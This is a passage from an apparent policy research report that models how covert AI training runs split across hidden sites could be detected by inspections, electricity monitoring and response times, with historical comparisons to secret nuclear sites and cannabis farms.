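Rahman (2026) built a simulator to estimate the loss at larger scales. The paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, is the full study behind MIRI's proposed memory limit. It assumes sites of no more than 16 H100-equivalents, connections of 100 megabits per second and a run of up to two years.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Sites | Cost of hardware | Compute for an equally good model in one cluster (FLOP) |
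|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The training compute in the first column already accounts for losses from poor synchronisation, and the last column also accounts for limited memory. Because each site can hold only a fairly small model, the operator has to train it on far more data than is efficient. Rahman points out that developers often overtrain small models on purpose because they are cheaper to use, so the last column somewhat overstates the loss from modest overtraining.

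Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP raises the hardware cost more than 120-fold but produces a model worth only about three times the compute. Splitting a run across tiny sites is therefore cheap for small violations and very expensive for large ones. Faster connections of 1 gigabit per second reduce the number of sites a 10^25 FLOP run needs from 34 to 16.

Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cheater can use them to hold a larger model without exceeding a limit on computing power. Limiting memory as well makes this harder. A memory cap of 1,280 gigabytes reduces the largest model that fits at one unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. Rahman estimates that the cap raises the cost of a 10^25 run by about 50%, less than the near-doubling in MIRI's earlier summary.

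The larger figures are extrapolations, because Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of the model and 16 billion parameters. The largest published run using this type of method, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2,000 times less than the 10^27 example. Rahman considers it well established that distributed training can exceed the proposed limits, but considers the numbers above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain.

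### Parshall's estimate of the inspections needed

Parshall modified this simulator to estimate how many buildings inspectors would need to visit. A site with its own electricity meter would usually stand out, so the estimate assumes that each site shares a meter with one host, a customer that uses at least five times as much power as the site. Inspectors visit potential hosts at random, never checking the same one twice. They succeed if they find at least one site within two years, the longest that Parshall expects a run to remain worthwhile.

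If a run has S sites among M possible hosts, and each visit to the right host succeeds with probability d, the total number of visits for a chance g of finding at least one site is:

M × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] / d

For example, a 10^26 run on 16-chip sites needs 131 sites. If there are about 234,000 possible hosts and visits always succeed, inspectors have to check 2.3% of the hosts, or about 2,600 a year, for a 95% chance of detection.

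The next table gives Parshall's results for a 95% target and an operator with as much memory as the model needs and connections of 1 gigabit per second. Each cell shows the number of sites, then the visits per year. The last column applies when inspectors don't know the size of the sites and have to allow for every size.

| Training compute (FLOP) | 16 chips per site | 128 chips per site | 2,048 chips per site | Visits per year, size unknown |
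|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^25 | 13 sites, 24,100 visits | 2 sites, 8,200 visits | 1 site, 330 visits | 40,000 |
| 10^26 | 131 sites, 2,600 visits | 18 sites, 1,600 visits | 1 site, 330 visits | 6,700 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 sites, 270 visits | 174 sites, 180 visits | 12 sites, 77 visits | 800 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A programme of that size would be large enough for every case in the table except a 10^25 run on sites of unknown size. For a 10^26 run on sites of unknown size, raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% less than doubles the number of visits needed, from 5,350 to 9,780 a year.

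Baker and colleagues list decentralised training as a challenge for inspections that look for hidden clusters. Parshall's figures suggest that it is a serious challenge for catching small violations but much less so for large ones, because a large run split across small sites needs so many sites.

### What could raise these numbers

The table assumes that inspectors always recognise a site when they visit its host. If they recognise it only half the time, most of the numbers double. A run at a single site is affected more, because inspectors who miss it have to work through the whole list again. For one 2,048-chip site, the number rises from 330 visits a year to 1,525. Even this assumes that a second visit is as likely to succeed as the first, but a site well hidden from one inspector is probably well hidden from the next.

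The table also leaves out the sites that Parshall's simple test of monthly electricity use missed. Adding their hosts to the list multiplies the number of visits by 1.9 at 16 chips per site and by 2.2 at 2,048. The two corrections multiply, so with both, a 10^26 run on 16-chip sites would require about 10,000 visits a year, still a third of OSHA's total, but a 10^25 run would require over 90,000.

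Like Parshall's other results, the estimates depend on honest American electricity records and leave out sites that generate their own power. The estimated number of hosts is also less certain for the largest sites than for smaller ones. A 2,048-chip site needs a host that averages more than 16 MW, but the largest building in the survey behind the estimates used 13 MW, so the estimate for sites of this size comes entirely from a model of American factories.

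A foreign verifier would be allowed far fewer visits. Rahman notes that the US and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. Even the smallest number in Parshall's table is four times that.

### Why duration drops out

Rahman discusses the choice between long and short runs only in general terms, and expects some cheaters to choose very long ones. Parshall's figures can be used to calculate how duration affects the risk under random inspections.

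Let m be the number of chips at each site, M the number of possible hosts for a site of that size, and v the number of visits a year. A run of W chip-years that lasts T years needs W/(mT) sites. Each visit therefore finds one with probability W/(mTM), and the detection rate is v times that. Over T years, the cumulative hazard is:

Λ = vW/(mM)

T cancels out, so the length of the run makes no difference. For sites of a fixed size, the size exponent β is exactly 1, as it is for registered chips.

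The product mM is the number of chips that would be hidden if every possible host had a site. It takes the place of the total number of registered chips in Shavit's analysis. The table below gives mM, calculated from Parshall's figures, and the chance of detecting the example run of 40,000 chip-years with an illustrative 50 visits a year.

| Chips per site (m) | Possible hosts (M) | Chips they could hide (mM) | Chance of detection |
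|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 234,000 | 3.7 million | 41% |
| 128 | 21,200 | 2.7 million | 52% |
| 2,048 | 690 | 1.4 million | 76% |

Making the sites 128 times larger reduces the number of possible hosts about 340-fold, but it also reduces the number of sites 128-fold, so the cumulative hazard rises only 2.6-fold. Small sites help the cheater, but much less than the number of possible hosts suggests.

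The pattern continues for a single site of 20,000 chips. Parshall estimates that about 50 American industrial sites use enough power to hide that many chips, so the number of sites times the number of chips is about 1 million. Inspectors could visit all 50 in a year, and satellites could probably find a site of that size anyway.

With 18 visits a year, the chance of detecting the example run would range from 18% with 16-chip sites to 40% with 2,048-chip sites. These figures assume that the inspections are in another country that has as many possible hosts as the US, and that its government shares accurate electricity records. A verifier with so few visits should use them to follow up tips and other evidence rather than to inspect sites at random.

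The formula is less accurate when a run has only one or two sites. It gives 1,060 visits a year for a 10^26 run at one 2,048-chip site, while Parshall's table gives 330. Parshall's inspectors never revisit a host, so they can check nearly the whole list in two years.

The inspectors do need those two years. A 2,048-chip site would finish a 10^25 run in ten weeks, by which time inspectors making 330 visits a year would have checked only 9% of the hosts. The table's figure of 330 visits a year is therefore enough only if the equipment stays in place long after the run ends. To reach 95% within the ten weeks, inspectors would have to make about 3,400 visits a year.

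### When small sites stop helping

The 2.6-fold advantage disappears if small sites need more than 2.6 times as many chip-years to train the same model. Published estimates differ on whether they do. For a 10^27 run on 16-chip sites with unlimited memory, Parshall finds that splitting the run adds only 6% to the number of sites. Epoch AI's simple extrapolation implies that moving from 2,048-chip to 16-chip sites would multiply the chip-years by about 3.2, which would more than cancel the advantage.

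A memory limit makes a much larger difference. If each 16-chip site has only 1,280 gigabytes, Parshall estimates that a 10^27 FLOP run needs 33,838 sites instead of 1,313. Inspectors would then need only ten visits a year for a 95% chance of finding one, compared with 77 if the cheater used 2,048-chip sites, so the smallest sites become the easiest to catch. The effect is weaker at 10^26 FLOP, where the limit raises the number of sites from 131 to 298 and cuts the visits needed from about 2,600 a year to 1,200.

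Slow connections also increase the number of sites a run needs. Rahman's estimate of 4,706 sites for a 10^26 run assumes connections a tenth as fast as Parshall's. With that many sites, about 75 visits a year would be enough. A memory limit is worth having even if some cheaters ignore it, because those who comply to avoid notice have to find many more hosts.

Duration does not cancel out completely, because adding sites makes each one less useful. To finish in half the time, an operator has to more than double the number of sites. On Epoch AI's scaling, it would take about 2.4 times as many sites and 18% more chip-years, which would raise the cumulative hazard by 18%. Random inspections therefore slightly favour longer runs. Set-up exposure also favours them, since every extra site requires another host and another installation.

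### More sites mean more people

Each small site needs somebody to provide the space and to install and repair the equipment. Parshall expects that electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something unusual. The number of people who could report the run therefore grows with the number of sites.

A run of W chip-years with m chips at each site requires W/m site-years of operation, regardless of how long the run lasts. The example needs 2,500 site-years with 16 chips per site and about 20 with 2,048. The table below assumes, for illustration, that three people know about each site. It uses the lowest and highest leak rates from Grimes and the same 50 random visits a year.

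| Chips per site | Sites for a two-year run | Person-years | Chance of detection, lowest leak rate | Chance of detection, highest leak rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 1,250 | 7,500 | 43% | 91% |
| 128 | 156 | 940 | 52% | 62% |
| 2,048 | 10 | 60 | 76% | 76% |

The safest site size for the cheater depends on the leak rate, which nobody knows to within a factor of 60. The smallest sites are still the safest at the lowest leak rate, but at the highest they are the most dangerous of the three sizes, and sites of 128 chips are the safest.

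The cheater could involve fewer people by having the same technicians look after many sites, but then one person could expose all of those sites. Parshall adds that a single technician could look after 130 sites only if they were close together, and the sites would then draw as much power as thousands of households from one part of the grid.

Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other private groups but not against states, which can keep their staff out of a foreign verifier's reach. The high leak rate is therefore more plausible for a company than for a government. Rahman expects chip registries with location checks, memory limits and short-notice inspections to work moderately well against a state.

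### What happens after inspectors find one site

Parshall counts inspections as successful once they find one site, but finding it does not stop the training, and its owner could still deny that it belongs to a larger run. In the 10^26 example with 131 sites, 2,600 visits a year would find about three sites in two years. If those three gave inspectors no information about the rest, the cheater would lose about 2% of its chips. Finding half the sites by random visits alone would require checking half of the 234,000 hosts.

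Newer training methods cope well with such losses. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that lets each group of chips work at its own pace. A central program merges their updates once a minimum number of groups have reported, leaving out any that are late or have failed. In simulations with 1.2 million chips and frequent breakdowns, dividing the chips into eight groups kept 88% of the capacity doing useful work, compared with 58% for a single group. Google designed the method for hardware failures, but it would also let a run continue after losing a group to an inspection.

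The first discovery is therefore most useful as a lead. MIRI expects inspectors to find evidence at one site that connects it to the others. Shared suppliers, payments or technicians could connect them. At the inspection rate in the 10^26 example, inspectors would find the first site within about six months in half of all such runs, leaving well over a year to trace the other sites.

Rahman recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation instead of one by one, because the remaining sites could otherwise continue the run. Under this approach, the verifier would have to keep its first discovery quiet, and training would continue while it looked for the other sites.

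## How do obsolescence and slow responses change the best size?

The formulas so far ignore two factors that make larger clusters more attractive to a cheater. A model finished after eight years may be outdated, and so less valuable than one finished after six months. A verifier that detects a fast run may also be unable to stop it in time.

### The longest run worth starting

AI chips and training methods keep improving. An operator who has to finish by a fixed date can start now with today's chips, or wait and use better ones for less time. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), a report for Epoch AI, calculates how long to wait.

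Suppose that computing power per dollar grows at a continuous rate of g a year, and that the operator spends a fixed budget on chips in year S and runs them until a deadline in year D. The total computation is then proportional to:

e^(gS) × (D − S)

The first factor grows with waiting and the second shrinks. Differentiating with respect to S and setting the result to zero gives g(D − S) = 1, so the best duration is:

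T = 1/g

Sevilla and colleagues put g at 0.281 for hardware, which gives a best run length of 3.6 years. If the deadline is ten years away, an operator who starts immediately gets ten years of computing at today's power. Waiting until 3.6 years before the deadline gives the equivalent of about 22 years, and waiting until the last year gives about 13.

Better training methods and growing budgets also reward waiting. If all three improve steadily, their growth rates add up:

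T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H is the growth rate of computing power per dollar, g_S is that of software efficiency, and g_I is that of spending. Using their 2022 estimates, Sevilla and colleagues found a limit of 1.2 years when they counted hardware and software, and 6.5 months when they counted all three.

Parshall applies the rule twice, once with today's growth rates and once with rates that might hold under a strict agreement. Rahman chose the second set after corresponding with Scher and colleagues about their draft agreement.

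| | Today | Strict agreement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computing power per dollar, yearly growth | 1.37-fold | 1.06-fold |
| Software efficiency, yearly growth | 3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Spending, yearly growth | 3.5-fold | 1.03-fold |
| Sum of continuous rates | 2.67 | 0.49 |
| Longest run worth starting | 4.5 months | 740 days |

The continuous rates are the natural logarithms of the yearly factors. The 740 days in the last column are why Parshall's largest run, the example used throughout, lasts about two years.

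The hardware estimate has little effect on the result for today. Epoch AI now estimates that computing power per dollar grows 49% a year, which would shorten the limit only from 4.5 to 4.4 months. The hardware and spending factors also multiply to 4.8, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports.

The rule sets an upper limit and does not predict how long developers will train. According to Epoch AI, training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's limit of about nine months, which does not account for spending, would stop that growth around 2027.

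### Which growth rates matter to a cheater?

Sevilla and colleagues had ordinary companies in mind, which can buy more and better chips every year. A cheater with a fixed stock of hidden chips gains less from waiting.

Growth in spending probably does not apply. Even for an ordinary company, it stops mattering if the company can add new chips mid-run, because the company no longer has to delay the start to benefit from a larger budget. For this reason, Epoch AI counts only hardware and software progress in its updated limit on run length, which is 8.6 months (90% confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2). If chip tracking prevents the cheater from buying any chips, neither a larger budget nor better chips will help.

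That leaves only software progress. At the 50% a year assumed under the strict agreement, the limit becomes 2.5 years instead of two. At today's rates, it would be 9 to 12 months. This range is based on three estimates that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares, which run from a halving of the required compute every eight months to a fourfold gain every year.

Software accounts for more than 80% of the total growth rate under the strict agreement, so the two-year limit depends mostly on how well the agreement restricts AI research. The 50% figure for software progress assumes imperfect enforcement, since the draft agreement aims to stop that progress completely. If enforcement held software progress to 10% a year, a cheater with a fixed stock of chips could reasonably start a ten-year run. An effective research ban would therefore make small, slow clusters more useful, and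 the verifier would have to look for them for longer.

The same rule applies to a cheater who wants to train a particular model as early as possible. If a run would take W/N years with today's software, waiting s years shortens it to (W/N)e^(−gs). The cheater finishes earliest by waiting until the run would take 1/g years. With 5,000 chips, the example run would take eight years if it started now. At 50% software progress a year, waiting 2.9 years would shorten the run to 2.5 years, so the cheater could finish in 5.4 years in total.

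Waiting also reduces exposure, because idle chips use no power and give off no heat. With β = 2 and the illustrative rates from earlier, the 5,000-chip cluster has a 57% chance of detection if it runs for eight years, and 42% if the cheater waits and the baseline risk of 0.1 a year applies throughout. Chip registers, inspections and informants can expose a cluster before it starts running, but power meters cannot.

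### Discounting works like extra baseline risk

The growth rates can also describe how quickly a finished model loses value as others catch up. Parshall uses them this way to justify the goal of finding covert runs within two years. This loss depends on everyone else's progress, so the rates for hardware and spending count even if the cheater cannot buy new chips.

Suppose that a model finished after T years is worth V × e^(−ρT), where V is its value if it were ready immediately and ρ is the yearly rate of decline. The cheater gets this value only if the run escapes detection, which has a probability of e^(−λT) for a constant detection rate. Ignoring penalties, the expected value is:

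V × e^(−ρT) × e^(−λT) = V × e^(−(λ+ρ)T)

Losing value at rate ρ therefore affects the cheater's choice exactly as raising the baseline rate from λ0 to λ0 + ρ would. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same equivalence for the risk that AI development ends in catastrophe. There, minimising the cumulative hazard plus the discount rate times the duration gives the same answer as maximising the discounted chance of survival.

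The best cluster size becomes:

N* = ((λ0 + ρ)/(b(β−1)))^(1/β)

The best size in the example rises from 20,000 chips to about 49,000 with β = 2, a baseline of 0.1 a year and ρ = 0.49. The table gives values as a share of V. Only ρ comes from a published calculation, and the detection rates are the same illustrative ones as before.

| H100 chips (N) | Duration | Chance of escaping | Value left at completion | Expected value |
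|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 | 8 years | 43% | 2% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 61% | 14% | 9% |
| 20,000 | 2 years | 67% | 38% | 25% |
| 49,000 | 10 months | 56% | 67% | 38% |
| 80,000 | 6 months | 43% | 78% | 33% |
| 160,000 | 3 months | 20% | 88% | 17% |

A cheater in a hurry accepts a 44% chance of detection instead of 33%, because the AI is worth more if it is ready sooner. The smallest clusters become almost pointless. In the version of the mathematical model with set-up exposure and β = 1, discounting raises the best size by a similar proportion, from 28,000 chips to 69,000.

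At today's growth rates, ρ would be 2.67 and the best size at β = 2 would be about 105,000 chips. The run would take less than five months and have a 66% chance of detection. An agreement that slows AI progress therefore encourages cheaters to use smaller clusters for longer and makes each run harder to detect.

The right value of ρ is debatable. If everyone else obeys the agreement, a secret model may keep its lead for years, and 0.49 would be too high. If the cheater expects the agreement to collapse soon, or suspects a rival of cheating too, even a short delay could greatly reduce the model's value. A single rate also does not account for deadlines, such as a war or an election, after which the model might be of little use.

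### What limits a faster run?

A cheater in a hurry cannot speed up a run indefinitely by adding chips. The chips update the model after every batch of data, and the updates must happen one after another. More chips can process a larger batch in the same time, but a larger batch helps only if it makes each update better.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe this with a formula from earlier research. If B is the batch size and B_c is a "critical batch size", the improvement from one update is:

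maximum improvement / (1 + B_c/B)

At the critical batch size, each update makes half the maximum possible progress. A batch four times as large makes 80%, so training needs 37.5% fewer updates but processes 2.5 times as much data. In the example, a cheater who started at the critical size and quadrupled both the batch and the number of chips would need about 100,000 chip-years instead of 40,000, so W would no longer be constant in T = W/N.

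Longer training runs can use larger batches, but the useful batch size grows more slowly than the amount of training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula in which the critical batch size grows as the 0.47 power of the amount of training data. Ten times as much data allows a batch about three times as large, so the run still needs more than three times as many updates.

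A cheater can also divide the model among more chips, but *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) points out that the chips then spend more time communicating and waiting for each other. The same limits apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that extra chips help most if each update takes about as long as before and the batch stays below its critical size.

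Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these constraints in a simulation. With H100s, they found that a three-month run can reach about 2 × 10^28 FLOP before moving data makes the chips noticeably less efficient. In their formula, this limit grows with the square of the duration. A run of 10^27 FLOP is a twentieth as large, so it could finish in about 3/√20 months, or 20 days, on roughly 700,000 chips.

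Below 20 days, extra chips would still shorten the run, but less efficiently. The time it takes to send signals between chips and start each calculation sets a minimum duration, however many chips the cheater has. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that these delays limit a three-month run to about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, which implies that the example run would take at least 15 hours.

Both durations are approximations derived here from their results. If the limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP is wrong by a factor of ten, the 20-day figure could be anywhere from 6 to 65 days. Faster growth in useful batch sizes would allow much shorter runs.

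The supply of chips is likely to restrict a covert run at least as much as the technical limits do. A million chips, the rough upper bound on how many are unaccounted for, would allow a run of about two weeks at full efficiency, but efficiency starts to fall when runs are shorter than 20 days. The technical limits do not rule out a three-month run on 160,000 chips, and they become important only if the cheater has several hundred thousand.

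### Response time

The response time R is how long the verifier takes, after detecting a run, to confirm the evidence, decide what to do and get somebody to switch off the chips. A national regulator with police powers might need days to stop a company. If a foreign government is running the cluster, diplomacy or sanctions could take months and might still fail. R could also be long for a run spread over many sites if the verifier traces all of them before acting.

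A detection less than R before the end of the run comes too late to stop it. The cumulative hazard that can lead to a successful response is therefore:

Λ = λ(N) × (W/N − R)

If the run lasts no longer than R, this hazard is zero. Here is the result for the example with β = 2 and an illustrative response time of three months:

| H100 chips (N) | Duration | Chance of detection before completion | Chance of being stopped |
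|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 4 years | 39% | 37% |
| 20,000 | 2 years | 33% | 30% |
| 40,000 | 1 year | 39% | 31% |
| 80,000 | 6 months | 57% | 35% |
| 120,000 | 4 months | 71% | 27% |
| 160,000 | 3 months | 80% | 0% |

The slow response makes little difference to a two-year run, because the verifier still has 21 months to find it. For a six-month run, the slow response halves the time available.

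Gan uses a similar calculation for an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. If one country secretly continues, the other has to find out early enough to restart its own programme before it loses its lead. The window for detection is the time the cheater needs to catch up, minus the delay in responding. The chance of detection in time is 1 − e^(−mw), where m is the monthly rate of detection and w is the window in months. Gan's detection rate does not depend on the size of the secret project, so the model cannot be used to compare large clusters with small ones.

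A fixed response time can become inadequate as a pause goes on. In Gan's main example, a secret project needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later, because computing capacity keeps growing. If responding takes three months, the time left to detect the project would shrink from 9 months to 2.7. At the detection rate Gan calculates for the start of the pause, 3.2% a month, the chance of detecting it in time would fall from 25% to 8%.

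The delay also shortens the time the agreement can last. Gan estimates that cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9 if they can respond immediately, until month 14.8 with a one-month delay, and until month 10.9 with a two-month delay. Gan presents these dates as results of illustrative inputs, not as forecasts.

### The fast and visible run

With a three-month response time, the cheater has two good choices, a cluster of about 24,000 chips or one of 160,000. The smaller cluster has a 29% chance of being stopped. The risk rises with size to a peak of 35% at about 74,000 chips, then falls to zero at 160,000 because the verifier's remaining time shrinks faster than the detection rate grows.

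The second choice is no longer covert in the usual sense, because the cheater expects the verifier to notice and relies on finishing first. At Parshall's 1.6 kW per chip, 160,000 chips would draw about 256 MW, far more than the 10 MW above which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable. Even certain detection would not prevent the run from finishing if the response took three months. Switching off the cluster afterwards would not undo the run, because a finished model is a file that the cheater can copy.

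A cluster needs at least W/R chips to finish training before the response. The next table, calculated from this formula, shows how a faster response raises this minimum.

| Response time (R) | Chips needed for 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 months | 800 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| 3 months | 1,600 | 16,000 | 160,000 |
| 1 month | 4,800 | 48,000 | 480,000 |
| 2 weeks | 10,400 | 104,000 | 1,040,000 |

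To finish the largest run before a response that came within two weeks, a cheater would need about as many chips as the upper bound for the whole world's hidden stock. Limits on data movement also mean that the run would take at least 20 days at full efficiency. Smaller violations are much harder to stop with a fast response. A run of 10^25 FLOP is still ten times the draft agreement's limit, and 10,400 chips could finish it in two weeks. Rahman similarly finds that limiting distributed runs to six months would still let cheaters exceed existing and proposed compute thresholds by wide margins.

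A cheater would also need to get the chips without being stopped. At the illustrative set-up hazard of 0.1 per 20,000 chips, acquiring the 160,000 chips for the fast run adds 0.8 to the cumulative hazard. If the verifier can act on a set-up detection before training finishes, the fast run has a 55% chance of being stopped, compared with 36% for a cluster of 20,000, so it is no longer the best choice for a cheater who cares only about not being stopped.

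A cheater who also values speed may still prefer it. The next table combines the three-month response time, β = 2 and ρ = 0.49. Expected value is again a share of what the model would be worth if it were ready immediately.

| H100 chips (N) | Chance of being stopped, including set-up | Expected value without set-up exposure | Expected value with set-up exposure |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20,000 | 36% | 26% | 24% |
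| 40,000 | 44% | 42% | 34% |
| 80,000 | 56% | 51% | 34% |
| 160,000 | 55% | 88% | 40% |

Without set-up exposure, expected value keeps rising with cluster size up to 160,000 chips, so a smaller, slower run has no advantage. With set-up exposure, a cluster of about 50,000 chips has an expected value of 35%, slightly below the fast run's 40%. A modest improvement in verification would make the smaller cluster the better choice, either by raising the set-up hazard per chip by about a quarter or by cutting the response time from three months to two.

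Set-up exposure gives no protection if the cheater hid the chips before the agreement began, and little if the chips are in declared data centres, where having them is legal. Google's Omaha site, with an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents, could do the example run in about ten weeks. Detection at such a site could take only hours if it has power meters, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on how quickly somebody could switch the chips off. Rules that let inspectors cut the power immediately would be more useful there than better detectors.

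An operator that rents chips has similar reasons to prefer a short run. Sevilla and colleagues note that developers who rent a small share of the available chips have an incentive to wait and then train briefly on a very large number of them. A government that can commandeer declared chips for a few months is in a similar position, since it does not have to acquire them secretly.

Finishing the run also does not guarantee a lasting advantage. In one of Gan's scenarios, the weaker country cheats throughout a 36-month pause and overtakes its rival's frozen AI systems. But the rival's research is much faster, so after the pause ends it is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, at month 39.6. A fast run is therefore most attractive if the cheater can use a temporary lead immediately.

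Penalties that still apply after the model is finished would also make the fast run less attractive. Suppose a cheater detected before completion faces a penalty equal to the model's value, even if the verifier responds too late to stop the run. If we ignore discounting and set-up exposure, a run on 160,000 chips would have a certain gain of 100% of the model's value and an expected penalty of 80%, for a net gain of 20%. A run on 20,000 chips would have an expected gain of 70% and an expected penalty of 33%, for a net gain of 37%.

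## How quickly have hidden programmes been found, and does a constant detection rate describe them?

The detection rates in the examples so far, such as 0.2 a year, are illustrative. No agreement limiting AI training is in force, so there are no covert runs to count, and a verifier has to estimate realistic rates from other hidden activities. Two useful comparisons are secret nuclear sites, which governments try to hide from foreign intelligence services, and illegal cannabis farms, which use about as much electricity as a 16-chip cluster.

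### Secret nuclear sites

The table lists five sites that Iran, Syria and North Korea built in secret. Four were for enriching uranium, which takes large numbers of centrifuges, and the fifth was a reactor. The dates are approximate and come from the public record of government statements, inspectors' reports and journalism. Start dates could be wrong by a year or more.

| Site | Size | Work began | Intelligence services knew | Public knew | Time until public | How it became public |
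|---|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Natanz, Iran | Room for about 50,000 centrifuges | 2000–2001 | Reportedly before the public | August 2002 | 2 years | An exiled opposition group announced it |
| Fordow, Iran | About 3,000 centrifuges | 2006–2007 | Before the public, exact date secret | September 2009 | 3 years | American, British and French leaders announced it |
| Al Kibar, Syria | Reactor producing about 25 MW of heat | 2001 | 2006–2007 | 2007–2008 | 7 years | Israel bombed it, and the US later released photographs |
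| Yongbyon enrichment hall, North Korea | About 2,000 centrifuges | 2009 | Unknown | November 2010 | 1.5 years | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists |
| Kangson, North Korea (suspected enrichment) | Unknown | Early 2000s | Reportedly years before the public | 2018 | 15 years | Independent analysts published its location |

A site often became public because somebody chose to reveal it. Israel had photographs from inside the Syrian reactor months before attacking it in September 2007, and the US did not release its evidence until April 2008. The public dates therefore overstate how long a verifier with good intelligence would need. The dates when intelligence services first knew about each site would be more useful for the model, but governments rarely publish them.

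We can't estimate the size exponent β from these cases, because differences in concealment could hide any effect of size. Natanz had room for about 17 times as many centrifuges as Fordow and became public after a similar time, but Fordow is inside a mountain and Natanz was an ordinary construction site in open country.

Four of the five sites also came to light while they were under construction or soon after. Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor before it had operated, and neither Iranian plant was enriching uranium when it became public. These discovery times are therefore better evidence about the risk of exposure during set-up than about the detection rate of a finished cluster. Teague and colleagues found that underwater data centres would likewise be easier to detect during construction than in operation.

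### What so few cases can support

If the detection rate is constant, the best estimate of it is the number of discoveries divided by the total time the sites stayed hidden. The four sites other than Kangson, which is excluded because its purpose is less certain, stayed hidden from the public for a total of 13.5 years. That gives a rate of 0.30 discoveries a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.65. For a two-year run, this interval implies a chance of detection between 15% and 73%.

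Adding Kangson cuts the estimate to 0.18 a year. One more programme that had run for 20 years without being detected would cut it to 0.10. The table omits programmes that nobody ever found and any that a government quietly abandoned, so the true rate is probably lower than the estimate from known cases.

The five cases are also too few to test whether the detection rate is constant. A constant rate of 0.18 a year would produce at least one wait of 15 years or more in about 31% of samples of five, so Kangson's 15-year wait is not strong evidence against a constant rate, even though the wait at Yongbyon was only 18 months.

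Allison and Herzog instead calculate a worldwide rate of 0.11 discoveries a year from 1991 to 2024, which implies about four discoveries in 34 years. To turn this into a detection rate for each programme, a verifier would need to know how many programmes were hidden at any one time. The rate for each programme would be 0.11 a year if one was hidden on average, and about 0.04 if three were.

In their main calculation, Allison and Herzog assume that states start secret programmes less often than this, at 0.05 a year, based on ten states that each have a 0.5% annual chance of starting one. Over a long period, the number of programmes discovered can't exceed the number started, so 0.05 looks low unless several of the discovered programmes began before 1991. Allison and Herzog call the figure conservative.

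They also cite International Atomic Energy Agency assessments that put the probability of detection at about 90%. That probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 2.3, which would be a rate of 1.15 a year if it covers two years and 0.23 a year if it covers ten.

### Electricity theft in British Columbia

Thousands of cannabis farms give much better statistics than five nuclear sites. Parshall reports that by the early 2010s, farms in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates from police seizures that each farm used 20 to 40 kW and that there were about 4,000 farms at the peak. These figures are roughly consistent, since 850 gigawatt-hours a year across 4,000 farms averages 24 kW each.

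The province's power company, BC Hydro, used about 9,000 new and existing devices to measure how much electricity entered each part of its network. It then compared this with the electricity that customers' meters recorded, a method called energy balancing. If more electricity entered an area than the meters recorded, somebody was probably stealing it. This let BC Hydro estimate where the illegal loads were, and it eventually reduced annual theft by more than 80%.

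The detection rate implied by that reduction depends on how many farms opened and closed. In a stable population, the number of farms equals the number that start each year multiplied by their average lifetime. If new farms kept starting at the old rate and used as much power as before, an 80% fall means that the average lifetime fell to a fifth of its earlier value, and that the rate at which farms were caught or gave up rose fivefold. If the new meters also discouraged half of the potential newcomers, that rate rose only 2.5-fold.

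Parshall describes several other successful searches:

- Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers whose average load exceeded 3.8 kW, about a seventh of what a 16-chip site would draw.
- A utility in Washington State found home cryptocurrency mines in 2018 by looking for sustained jumps in consumption.
- Malaysia's national power company detected 5,133 thefts through smart meters between 2021 and 2025.

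These cases show that the methods work, but they don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many similar users went unnoticed. They also involve private individuals in places where the utility wanted to find them. BC Hydro's method, energy balancing, reveals only electricity that nobody has paid for. It would miss a cluster whose operator pays the bill, so the verifier would have to recognise the cluster from its pattern of use.

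### What forecasters expect for a hidden AI project

The most detailed published scenario is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. Its covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million at the time.

A supplement to the scenario, quoted in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's research plans, estimates that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute (80% confidence interval) if it began a year before the deal. With 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide, that would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The 1.5% in Astral Codex Ten's summary is therefore close to the worst case in this range. In a podcast summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox similarly put about 99% of compute in large data centres that governments could declare, which leaves about 1% elsewhere.

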